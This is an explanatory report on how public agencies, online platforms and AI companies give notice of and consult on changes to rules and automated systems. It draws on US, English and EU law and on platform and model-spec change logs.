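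The department then took comments, held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule for the same algorithm. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October. By then, almost 2,400 applications were waiting, and more than 2,800 people already in the programme were overdue for their yearly assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, said the department could have gone back to using nurses. In January 2019 the department switched to a different method, and his organisation soon heard from about 30 people who had lost their care under the new method.

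In *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal against the ban as moot because a new rule had replaced the old one. A week later it overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, holding that the emergency rule had satisfied Griffen's order. The chief justice dissented, saying the department had offered no evidence of an emergency. The court never gave a final ruling on whether the 2015 notice was good enough, so the 2017 decision on the plaintiffs' chances of winning is the main precedent.

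*Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019) was about much larger sums. Medicare pays extra to hospitals that treat many poor patients, and the amount depends partly on the share of a hospital's Medicare patient days that are for people on a low-income benefit. HHS had to decide whether to count patients in Medicare Part C, the privately run version of the programme. If a hospital has 1,000 days for ordinary Medicare patients, 200 of them for people on the benefit, its share is 20%. If it also has 500 days for Part C patients, 50 of them for people on the benefit, counting those days lowers the share to about 17%, and the hospital gets less money for treating the same people.

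HHS proposed in 2003 to leave Part C patients out of this fraction, then issued a final rule in 2004 that put them in. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal. That same year, HHS posted a spreadsheet with the 2012 fractions for about 3,500 hospitals and noted that they included Part C patients, and hospitals sued again.

HHS argued that this was an interpretive rule and therefore exempt. The Supreme Court ruled against it seven to one, but on narrow grounds, as SCOTUSblog's *Notice and comment under the Medicare Act* explains. Medicare's own statute requires notice and comment for any policy that changes a "substantive legal standard" for payment, and doesn't include the APA's exemption for interpretive rules. The Court did not say whether the spreadsheet would have been exempt under the APA, so *Allina* is strong authority for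 Medicare but rather weak for other agencies. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, feared that the decision could force HHS to take comments on much of its guidance. In Courthouse News' *Supreme Court Nixes Medicare-Reimbursement Formula*, a lobbyist said the ruling would make the department "less nimble".

The dispute over the formula continues. HHS put a rule for the earlier years through notice and comment, proposing it in August 2020 and finishing it in June 2023. It received about 110 comment letters (Federal Register, 2023). Montefiore Medical Center in New York said the new rule cost it nearly $11 million for 2006 alone. In *Montefiore Medical Center v. Kennedy* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the rule because it was unlawfully retroactive and HHS had not properly considered comments about its financial effects. The court nevertheless agreed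 with HHS about what the statute meant, left the department free to try again, and did not order it to recalculate Montefiore's payment. HFMA's *Federal court vacates Medicare DSH rule affecting 2005-2013 payments* (2026) puts the total at stake at $3 billion to $4 billion and reports that about 130 other hospitals have brought a similar case.

New York's health department has lost twice over payments to the companies that handle payroll and paperwork for disabled people who hire their own home-care aides. In July 2019 it used a policy document to replace an hourly rate with fixed monthly sums in three tiers. In *Matter of Consumer Directed Personal Assistance Assn. of N.Y. State v Zucker* (2019), the New York Supreme Court, Albany County, which is a trial court, declared the policy void and restored the old method. The department had cited its own regulation, which let it set rates. The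 judge answered that an agency can't use its own regulation to avoid the rulemaking statute, and added that the state constitution requires agencies to file such rules before they take effect. The department appealed but suspended the change, according to LeadingAge New York's *DOH Appeals CDPAP FI Court Decision*.

In August 2024 the department changed the rates again without proposing a rule, this time through its arrangements with health insurers, and expected to save 9.5% on average. *New York Court Strikes Down CDPAP Reimbursement Changes* (Rathore, 2025) describes the department's argument that the rates were merely contract terms. The court disagreed in March 2025 because the insurers and payroll companies had to follow the rates and could not negotiate them. Agencies that buy AI systems may well try the same argument, since a vendor's contract can specify the model, the cut-off and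 the permitted error rate.

The New York companies had asked the court to block the new rates while the case went on. According to the law firm Littler, the court refused because the companies could calculate their losses and recover the money later. They were therefore subject to the new rates for more than seven months before the court found them unlawful, and Rathore wrote that it was unclear whether the companies would get the difference back. The Arkansas plaintiffs got early protection because money paid later can't make up for missed meals. A benefits claimant falls somewhere in between, because the delayed payment is easy to calculate but the harm from an eviction is not.

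The New York rulings stressed that the rates applied to everyone regardless of individual facts. An agency that uses a language model could argue, as these agencies could not, that the model reads each person's file and weighs individual facts much as the Arkansas nurses did, so there is no fixed rule for anyone to comment on. But unlike a single nurse or caseworker, the model assesses every claim. The argument would be more convincing if the model only summarised each file and a caseworker made the decision.

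### Whether a new model should reopen the procedure

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the most detailed answer to what should happen when an agency replaces or retrains a model. Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who wants agencies to use more AI, objects that the Administrative Procedure Act assumes occasional, separate decisions, while AI systems change all the time. Agencies would stop improving their systems if every adjustment needed full rulemaking, but they could change the effective rule without telling anyone if no adjustment did.

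His proposal starts with a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would compile before relying on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe what the system does and how much freedom human reviewers have to overrule it. It would also cover the training data, test results for different groups of people, attempts to make the system fail, plans for monitoring it, and how far individual decisions can be reconstructed. It would name the officials responsible and disclose any limits the vendor places on access. A change log would record each retraining or change of data, with reasons. A system that sorts the post would need much less documentation than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

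The dossier would be part of the administrative record, the file that a court reviews when someone challenges an agency's decision. A claimant's lawyer could then argue, for instance, that the agency never tested the system on people who work for cash.

The second part is the material-model-change trigger. Caputo gives four factors for deciding whether an update is material:

- Outcomes: does the update substantially change how many people the agency approves or refuses, or how the results fall across protected groups? The agency would set a threshold in advance, and a change beyond it would presumptively count.
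- Reasoning: do different facts now drive the results? A disability model might start relying on medical evidence instead of work history. Even if the totals stayed the same, applicants would need to send different documents.
- Populations: does the update make the system worse for one group while improving it overall?
- Architecture: has the agency moved to a different kind of model, or only retrained the existing one?

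When an update is material, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the effects it expects. It would not normally have to propose a rule and take comments, though Caputo wants the duties to grow with the size of the change.

For the benefits system, the update that raised the flagged share from 4% to 6% would almost certainly be material, and the prompt edit about payslips probably would be too. The reasoning factor is the most useful addition to the earlier tests because it identifies the changes that people can act on.

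It is also the hardest to measure. Caputo suggests running the same cases through the old and new versions and checking whether the activity inside the network has changed. Retraining nearly always changes that activity a little, so someone would have to decide how much change matters. If the agency has switched to an entirely different model, the two networks may have no matching parts to compare. A simpler check would be to remove the payslip from a few hundred old claims and see how much the risk score moves under each version. An agency could do the same for a recent change of address or a foreign name.

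The legal basis is weaker than the test. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that courts can't make an agency take comments before it changes an interpretive rule, because the APA doesn't require it. Caputo replies that a material change to a model effectively amends the agency's rule, so the APA's existing procedure for amendments should apply. This argument works if the agency adopted the original standard through notice and comment, but if the original was exempt as an interpretation or an internal procedure, its replacement will usually be exempt too.

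His reply also fits awkwardly with the lighter duty he proposes. An agency must follow the whole procedure, including comments, to amend a binding rule, while for an exempt rule it may have to publish the change but doesn't have to explain the expected effects. A court would have trouble finding a basis for the lighter duty in the APA, so Congress would probably have to create it unless agencies adopted it voluntarily.

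Caputo proposes that courts presume the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency kept its dossier up to date and had independent auditors verify its work. This would give agencies a reason to cooperate. Challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed. The proposal would depend heavily on the auditors, and Caputo accepts that bodies such as the Government Accountability Office would need more technical staff.

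### Time, and the evidence on comments

The strongest practical objection to taking comments on model changes is that it takes too long. Caputo gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years and 700,000 comments, and the explanation, which was meant to be concise, ran to 200 pages. HHS took almost three years to finish its Medicare rule, with only about 110 letters to answer. In 2009, GAO looked at 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. OpenAI moves its chat-latest alias so often that if an agency began rulemaking on one model, the model would be replaced long before the agency finished.

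The number of systems adds to the problem. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If each of the 445 changed four times a year and every change needed its own rulemaking, agencies would have to complete 1,780 more rulemakings a year.

The legal minimum is much shorter than these averages. Agencies spend much of the time on studies, internal review and preparing for lawsuits. An agency that changes a cut-off has less to study than one that sets a national air-quality standard. Arkansas went from a court ban to a finished rule in under five months, including hearings, although it already had the algorithm and was eager to restore it. Five months is too slow for quarterly retraining but reasonable for a standard that may last for years.

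That suggests taking comments on the standard and not on each version of the model. The benefits agency could propose the published plan suggested earlier as a rule, with its range for flagged claims, and add a list of the kinds of evidence the system may use and a maximum time for investigations. Once the rule was final, the agency would need a new proposal only for a version that broke the rule's limits, and it would publish other changes with their test results. In an emergency, such as a sudden wave of forged payslips, the agency could rely on good cause and take comments afterwards. The rule would have to be specific. If it merely let the agency use "appropriate automated tools", the agency would be trying what New York tried in 2019, when New York claimed that a vague regulation allowed it to set any rate it liked.

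Notice and comment is worth the trouble only if comments affect the rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research, which is mixed. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later work by Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

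The remaining third or so of citations did accompany a change, though the agency may have planned some of those changes anyway. Mass campaigns seem to have very little effect. Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency told researchers that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which few benefits claimants can supply.

Tran and colleagues' own study gives an idea of whose comments get left out. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then removed attachments shorter than two pages because these were unlikely to have much substance. This excluded 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. Among the remaining comments, businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did, once the researchers adjusted for length. So companies do not seem to be prevailing simply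 by giving officials more research. However, the study did not examine whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

A comment can also matter after the agency has rejected it. HHS lost its 2023 Medicare rule partly because it had dismissed hospitals' comments about money. If a claimants' group tells an agency in writing that its model mistreats cash workers and gets no proper answer, the group can use that in a court challenge. One well-documented letter is more useful in such a challenge than thousands of copies of the same complaint.

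### Consultation in England

England has no general statute like the APA. A public body must consult when a particular law requires it, when it has promised to, or when it has an established practice of doing so. Judges then apply four requirements from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The body must consult while it can still change its mind, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously consider the responses.

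Meeting the second requirement can take more than describing the proposal. In 2012 Haringey, another London borough, consulted residents about cutting the help it gave poor households with their local tax. It presented the cut as more or less unavoidable and did not mention that it could raise the tax or use its reserves instead. The UK Supreme Court held in 2014 that the consultation was unlawful, but it only made a declaration to that effect because it thought making the council consult again would be disproportionate. Under this ruling, an English benefits office that had to consult on a stricter fraud model might need to tell people about the alternatives, such as hiring more investigators.

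English courts have also ruled against secret policies. Between 2006 and 2008, the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while they waited for deportation decisions, but officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the detentions were unlawful because people are entitled to know the policy that officials actually apply and to argue their case under it. It awarded the two men who had appealed £1 each because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy.

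## How online platforms announce changes to their rules

Online platforms can change their rules much faster than public agencies, because in most countries no law requires them to propose a rule first or answer comments. A new policy can take effect the day they post it. Platforms also enforce standards that they never publish, much as the Home Office did with its detention policy.

A large platform usually keeps a rule in three layers. The public policy is the rule text. Reviewer guidance tells the company's moderators how to apply it, with definitions, exceptions and borderline examples, roughly as a prompt does for a model. Classifiers and their thresholds determine which posts the system removes automatically and which it sends to a person. Users can read the public policy, but they mostly learn about the guidance and thresholds from leaks, company announcements or what happens to their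 own posts.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

On Tuesday 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, would "remove restrictions on topics like immigration and gender". By Thursday the company's published rules contained the looser wording (Fortune, 2025), so users had at most two days' notice.

The change relaxed the rules, so nobody had to stop posting anything, but it affected the people the old wording had protected. Someone who ran a Facebook group for transgender teenagers might have wanted a few weeks to write stricter rules for the group and find more moderators.

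Other parts of the announcement followed different timetables. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States on 7 April, three months after announcing the decision. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 7 January that Meta would require much higher confidence from its automated systems before they removed a post, and would act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. He gave no figure for the new threshold and no date. That week The Intercept, a news site, published leaked training material with examples of posts that reviewers should now leave up.

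| Part of the change | Announced | Took effect | Where the public could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser hate speech rules | 7 January | In the published rules by 9 January | The policy itself |
| End of US fact-checking | 7 January | 7 April | Company announcements |
| Higher threshold for automatic removal | 7 January | No date given | A company announcement, without the figure |
| New examples for reviewers | Not announced | Unknown | Leaked documents |

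The higher threshold may have affected more posts than the new wording did, because it applied to many kinds of violation. Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The drop shows that its operating settings had changed, but a user whose post was removed in late January couldn't tell whether Meta had applied the old threshold or the new one.

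That April, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

### What the change logs contain

Meta keeps a change log for each of its main content policies on its Transparency Center website. Each entry is only a date, which links to the wording from that time. The log for the misinformation policy has eleven entries between 14 July 2023 and 7 April 2025, or about one every two months, though two of them are only nine days apart. It has entries for 7 January and 7 April 2025, so a patient reader could reconstruct how the text changed as fact-checking ended.

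This is useful to a researcher or someone appealing a removal. It is less useful to a person who just wants to know what changed, because the list of dates doesn't include a summary or a reason, or show whether a change was a corrected comma or a new ban. It also has no separate effective date, so readers have to assume that Meta started enforcing the text on the day it posted it.

Meta's *Policies* page states that updates posted in the Transparency Center "serve as notice" to users. In Meta's view, then, even a person who never visits the site has received notice of every change. This is harder to defend for people who read the rules in other languages. Meta's *Community Standards* (2026) tells readers to treat the US English version as the primary document because it is the most up to date, so someone who checks the rules in Portuguese may be reading an older version than the one Meta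 enforces.

Platforms sometimes report enforcement changes outside a policy's change log, on another page of the same website. Meta, for example, keeps a table of the Oversight Board's recommendations and its own responses. In August 2026 it agreed to implement part of a recommendation to use its new AI systems to detect more violations of its privacy policy. That could lead to many more removals without changing the policy's text, so a user who read only the policy's change log would miss it.

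X, formerly Twitter, keeps earlier versions of its terms of service in a public archive, each with its effective date. The terms it published in mid-October 2024 took effect on 15 November, so users had about a month to read them. X promises not to apply changes retroactively and to try to notify users of important revisions, for example by email.

X's archive covers the contract, but the detailed rules on what people may post are on separate help pages. In April 2023 the company deleted a line from its hateful conduct policy that had banned deliberately calling transgender people by their former names or the wrong gender, and did not announce the change. The advocacy group GLAAD noticed later that month, and copies of the page saved on the Internet Archive confirmed the deletion. Like Meta's change logs, X's archive does not record when a classifier or a threshold changes.

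### The Digital Services Act

Three EU laws require platforms to give some kind of notice. The broadest, the Digital Services Act, applies to online services of all kinds and protects everyone who uses them in the EU.

Article 14(2) of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires services to "inform the recipients of the service of any significant change" to their terms and conditions. The Act defines terms and conditions broadly enough to include Meta's community standards. Its preamble gives a change to the rules on what people may post as an example of a significant change, so Meta's new hate speech rules of January 2025 would almost certainly count.

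The article sets no minimum notice period. It does not require the service to tell people before the change takes effect, or specify how to tell them. Meta could argue that posting an update is enough, but the phrase "inform the recipients" suggests something closer to a message than to a page people would have to look for.

Article 14(2) applies only to changes in the terms, which leaves out many operating settings. Article 14(1) requires the terms to describe the service's moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. Article 27, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, requires them to also include the main parameters of any system that recommends content. Suppose a platform's terms state that a classifier removes some posts automatically and a person hears every appeal. If the platform replaced that person with a language model, it would have to rewrite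 the terms and, since the change is significant, tell its users. If it lowered the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, the terms would still be accurate, and Article 14(2) would probably not apply.

Article 17 deals with individual decisions. A service that stores users' content, such as a social network, must give reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops someone's payments, or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The user must receive the reasons by the date the restriction starts, at the latest. They must include:

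- what the restriction is, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means to find the content or to decide
- the law or the term that the service relied on, and why the content breaches it
- how to challenge the decision

The exceptions include deceptive bulk advertising and users whose contact details the service doesn't have. Even so, Jasmine Ault, who lost her Facebook account in Toronto, would have been entitled to much more explanation than she got if she had lived in France.

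All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. That could help outsiders notice when enforcement becomes stricter, because a lower threshold should produce more statements citing the same rule. It would help individual users less, because Article 17 doesn't require the platform to say when the rule last changed. A user may first learn of a new rule from the message telling them they've been penalized for breaking it.

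### Fifteen days for businesses

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation gives shops that sell through an online marketplace much clearer rights than ordinary users have. It also protects other businesses that reach consumers through a platform, such as hotels on booking sites and app developers. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as still in force.

Under Article 3(2), the platform must notify these businesses of any proposed change to its terms on a "durable medium", which is a form they can keep and reproduce unchanged, such as an email. A web page that the platform can edit later would not normally qualify. The change cannot take effect for at least 15 days, or longer if businesses need more time for technical or commercial adjustments. Businesses can end the contract during the notice period.

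Suppose a marketplace emails its sellers on 1 March that every second-hand phone will need a battery certificate. The earliest it can apply the rule is 16 March. A seller who can't get certificates by then has time to list her phones elsewhere. But if she lists another phone on the marketplace on 3 March, she normally waives the rest of her notice period under the regulation. Listing new goods doesn't automatically waive the notice period when it has to be longer because the change requires significant technical adjustments to her goods.

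Any change a platform makes without the required notice is void, and a seller can rely on this even if no regulator intervenes. Retroactive changes are also unlawful unless a legal duty requires them or they benefit the seller. A platform can skip the 15-day notice period when the law requires a faster change, or when it faces an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud, malware or a data breach.

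The regulation covers some operating settings too. Article 5 requires platforms to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. If a marketplace started ranking sellers mainly by delivery speed instead of price, it would have to change the terms and wait 15 days. It would not have to disclose the algorithm itself.

The Commission has proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. (The amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties came from a separate proposal.) Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands object in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. They accept that parts of the regulation overlap with newer laws, but point out that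 without Article 3(2) businesses would lose advance notice of changed terms and the right to leave because of them. The proposal would keep the duty to give reasons for restrictions until the end of 2032, but not the 15 days' notice of changed terms.

Göhsl (2026) writes in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that repeal would also require lawmakers to amend the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms and borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating in October 2026, according to *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* by BILL, an automated legislation tracker.

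### Notice to platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. It comes closer than the other two laws to requiring notice whenever a system changes, even if the rule text stays the same.

Article 9 (text on EUR-Lex) requires platforms to tell workers in writing about automated systems that monitor them or help make decisions about them. For decision-making systems, the information must include the types of decision, the data and main parameters used, the relative importance of those parameters, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing pay. Workers must get the information by their first working day, whenever they ask for it, and before any change that affects working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance.

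Suppose a delivery app offers the best shifts to couriers with the highest scores. The score is 60% customer rating and 40% the share of offered jobs that a courier accepts. One courier has a rating of 0.9 but accepts only half the jobs, because she avoids long trips at night, so her score is 0.74. The app then swaps the two weights, and her score falls to 0.66. The directive requires the app to tell her before the swap, so she can decide whether to start accepting more jobs. The Digital Services Act's rule on changed terms would apply only if the new weights altered something in the app's terms.

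But the directive sets no minimum notice period either, so a message the evening before might be enough. It is also unclear what the app's operator would have to disclose if it replaced the formula with a neural network, whose inputs may have no fixed weights. The operator could still test how much a courier's acceptance rate affects her chance of a good shift, and tell her the result.

Workers' representatives get more detailed information, and the platform must consult them before it decides on substantial changes to its use of these systems. They can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. If there are no representatives, the platform must inform the workers directly. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

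### Missed deadlines and thin enforcement

Only four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reported that unions feared some of the others would weaken existing protections. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten countries had finished consultations or published plans.

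Some of the remaining countries may take a while to implement the Platform Work Directive. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, wrote that Czechia expected the main parts of its law to apply from January 2027. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, wrote that France was still drafting its law at the start of December. They put the number of people who work through apps in the EU at about 43 million.

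The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, so a courier in Paris generally can't enforce it in court against a private company until France passes a law. The Commission can take late countries to court, but that is slow. In September 2026, after most member states had missed deadlines for other directives, it sent them formal letters and gave them two months to reply, The Brussels Times reported in *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

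Once national laws exist, breaches of Article 9 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same ceiling as in the EU's data protection law. Regulators have already used that law in similar cases. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million, partly for not properly telling its riders how its automated systems worked.

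In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons for restrictions, by restricting the account of Danny Mekić without giving him proper reasons. Mekić, a Dutch researcher who paid for a premium account, had found in 2023 that other users had trouble finding his profile in searches. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties: the design of its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

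The duty to announce changed terms is harder to enforce because a user who never received an email about new terms may not know there is anything to complain about, while one who loses an account has a strong reason to sue. Businesses are in a better position because an unannounced change to their terms is void. The four governments report a growing number of complaints under the platform-to-business regulation.

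### What independent archives have measured

Outsiders began keeping copies of platforms' rules because the platforms' own records were incomplete. The Open Terms Archive, an open-source project, regularly downloads the terms of online services and saves a new version when the wording changes. Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin created the Platform Governance Archive in 2021, starting with Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram. Its second version uses the Open Terms Archive's tools to track 79 policies from 18 platforms every day, according to the institute's *Platform Governance Archive v2*.

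Estimates of how often rules change depend heavily on what researchers count. *All Change No Fix*, a report by the campaign group Decode Democracy, found 321 policy changes at nine services between August 2019 and January 2021. Facebook made 110 of them, or about six a month. The total includes new features as well as new rules. The period also included a pandemic and a US presidential election, so the figure would probably be lower in a quieter year.

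Volunteers write most of the rules for Reddit's thousands of communities. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked those rules for seven and a half months and found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of them in any week. At that rate, a community with ten rules would see at most about five edits a year. Many edits were trivial, such as an added full stop, but others mattered a great deal to some members. One summer, for example, the r/antiwork community extended a ban on politicians and chief executives to cover employers, landlords and police.

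*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) studied Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023 and found that wholesale replacement of rulebooks was common. It sorted rules into categories and counted a rulebook as replaced if more than half of the categories across the old and new versions appeared in only one version. For example, a community with rules on harassment, spam and self-promotion might drop the last and add rules on politics and AI-generated images. Three of the five categories would then appear in only one version, so the study would count this as a replacement.

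These findings are compatible, because a community can leave its rules alone for years and then rewrite them in a weekend. The rewrite matters more to members. When most of the page is new, a list of individual edits may not help them much, and a short explanation of how the new rules differ would probably be more useful.

Archives can't show how often platforms tell users about changes, because they record when a page changed but not whether the platform emailed users about it. To measure this, researchers would need to keep accounts on many platforms, in several countries, and save every message they received.

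*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) examined services that offer romantic AI companions. Two Chinese services, Xingye and Zhumengdao, promised to tell users about major changes, usually through a message or banner in the app. Grok, xAI's chatbot, was the only one that let users compare earlier versions of its terms, but those terms also said that, for its global users, changing the "Effective Date" at the top of the page was sufficient notice. Even with an archive, then, users may not learn of a change in time to act on it.

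### Whether continued use amounts to acceptance

X and several of the companion services treat continued use as agreement to the new terms. This follows contract-law reasoning that a company offers its service on certain conditions. Users who dislike the new conditions can leave, so those who stay are taken to have accepted them by conduct.

Platforms have a good practical reason to treat continued use as acceptance of new rules. If a platform needed every user to click to accept a change to its harassment policy, people who ignored the message would stay under the old policy. Moderators would have to look up which rules each poster had agreed to, and harassers might be the most likely to withhold agreement. Even the platform-to-business regulation includes a limited version of this idea, since a seller who lists new goods during the notice period can lose the rest of it.

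But conduct can't show agreement to terms that a person doesn't know about. Joe Douglas, a telephone customer in California, kept using Talk America's service for four years after the company posted new terms on its website that added charges and took away his right to sue in court. In 2007 a US federal appeals court held that he wasn't bound by them, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website to see whether their contract has changed. Meta's position that posting an update serves as notice looks rather weak by that standard, although courts may treat rules about posts differently from new charges.

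Announcing a rule change solves only part of the problem, because many users can't realistically leave the platform. A courier who rejects an app's new terms may lose her income, and a shop may lose years of customer reviews. People in this position might read the new terms carefully, object to them and click "agree" anyway.

In 2018, Facebook made users click to accept new terms if they wanted to keep using the site, and it later deleted two users' posts as hate speech. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2021 that the click was valid acceptance. But it struck down the terms on deleting posts and blocking accounts as unfair, because Facebook had not committed itself to telling users about a deletion, giving them reasons and hearing their side.

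Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they apply and enforce their terms. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* explains that EU law had almost no explicit duty of this kind before the Act.

Users' reactions to an announcement are weak evidence of whether they accept the new rules. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) collected posts by X users before, during and after the announcement of new terms. In communities the study classed as sensitive, posts rose from 2,038 to 3,336, then fell to 2,148. Users may have come to accept the terms or grown tired of complaining, and some who objected may have left.

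User acceptance is a poor basis for content rules because these rules mainly protect other people. A ban on threats should apply even to users who don't agree to it. The contract argument, that users accept a change by staying, is more relevant when the change takes something from them, such as a share of their earnings or the right to keep their posts out of AI training. A platform that relies on this argument should at least message users, allow enough time before the change takes effect, and let people take their data or reviews with them if they leave. The argument still couldn't justify a new classifier threshold, because users can't accept a threshold they have never heard of.

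## How AI companies version their rules for models and users

AI companies, like social networks, publish usage policies for their users. Some also publish a model spec, which states how the company intends its models to behave. A user who breaks a usage policy can lose their account. When a model departs from its spec, the company has nobody to penalise, so it has to retrain the model, change the system around it or rewrite the spec.

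OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives an example of how the two documents work together. A model should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting, but if the user claims to run a small shop and asks which methods to look out for, it should list some. If a thief pretends to own a shop to get that list, OpenAI treats this as misuse by the user, which falls under its usage policies, and may act against the thief's account.

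Usage policies can bind people who have never heard of the company behind them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits inputs to its Claude models, including customers of other businesses that have built Claude into their products. A passenger who types a complaint into an airline's chatbot might be subject to Anthropic's rules without knowing it. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may issue a warning or limit or end the user's access.

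### Five weeks' notice of a new usage policy

Anthropic updates its usage policy about once a year. It published the latest version on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. This gave users five weeks' notice, more than twice the 15 days that EU law gives businesses on online marketplaces. The top of the policy shows the effective date and a link to the previous version.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the post that announced the new version, summarises the changes and gives reasons for them. For example, state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already banned this, but in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so Anthropic gathered the bans into one new section. It also added controls for physical actions Claude takes on its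 own, and a rule about abusive behaviour towards its models.

Anthropic describes most of the updates as clarifications, which may be accurate, but the exceptions mattered a good deal to some users. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new rules lift the blanket ban on political campaigns using Claude for personalised vote targeting and remove journalism from the list of high-risk uses. The changes took effect after the US elections on 3 November, so campaigns preparing for that vote remained under the old ban. Newsrooms that had added checks to meet the high-risk requirements had five weeks to decide whether to keep them.

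The effective date covers only the rule text, not the safeguards with which Anthropic blocks or limits some outputs in real time.

### The Model Spec since 2024

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, with three objectives, six rules and ten default behaviours. It invited public feedback for two weeks and promised to report over the following year on changes and its response to the feedback.

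OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a much longer version of the Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI placed the text in the public domain and published the source in a public repository. It said it would no longer write a blog post for every update, and directed readers to a website that always shows the latest version. OpenAI says the repository contains every version released since 12 February 2025, but not the 2024 draft. With the source text of two versions, anyone can use ordinary software to mark the changes between them in seconds.

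OpenAI labels versions of its Model Spec by date instead of number. It announces updates in its *Model Release Notes*, which also cover new and retired models. For the latest revision, it also published a separate post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

| Version | Main changes that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New principles for models that take actions; a new top level of authority called "root" |
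| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm extended to signs of delusions and mania; a new section on users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and on questions with false premises; a new section on being clear about what the model can do |
| 29 October 2026 | The whole text reorganised around five values; most style guidance retired |

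The Model Spec's notes have an eight-month gap between December 2025 and August 2026. During that time, OpenAI released several new models and repeatedly adjusted the tone of those already in ChatGPT, so anyone who followed only the Model Spec would have missed most of the changes.

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a broad group from different departments approves the final text, and that dozens of people have contributed wording. Most updates start from public complaints, problems that staff notice in testing, changes to safety policy, or new products. Some changes are made for a particular group of users, such as the principles for teenagers.

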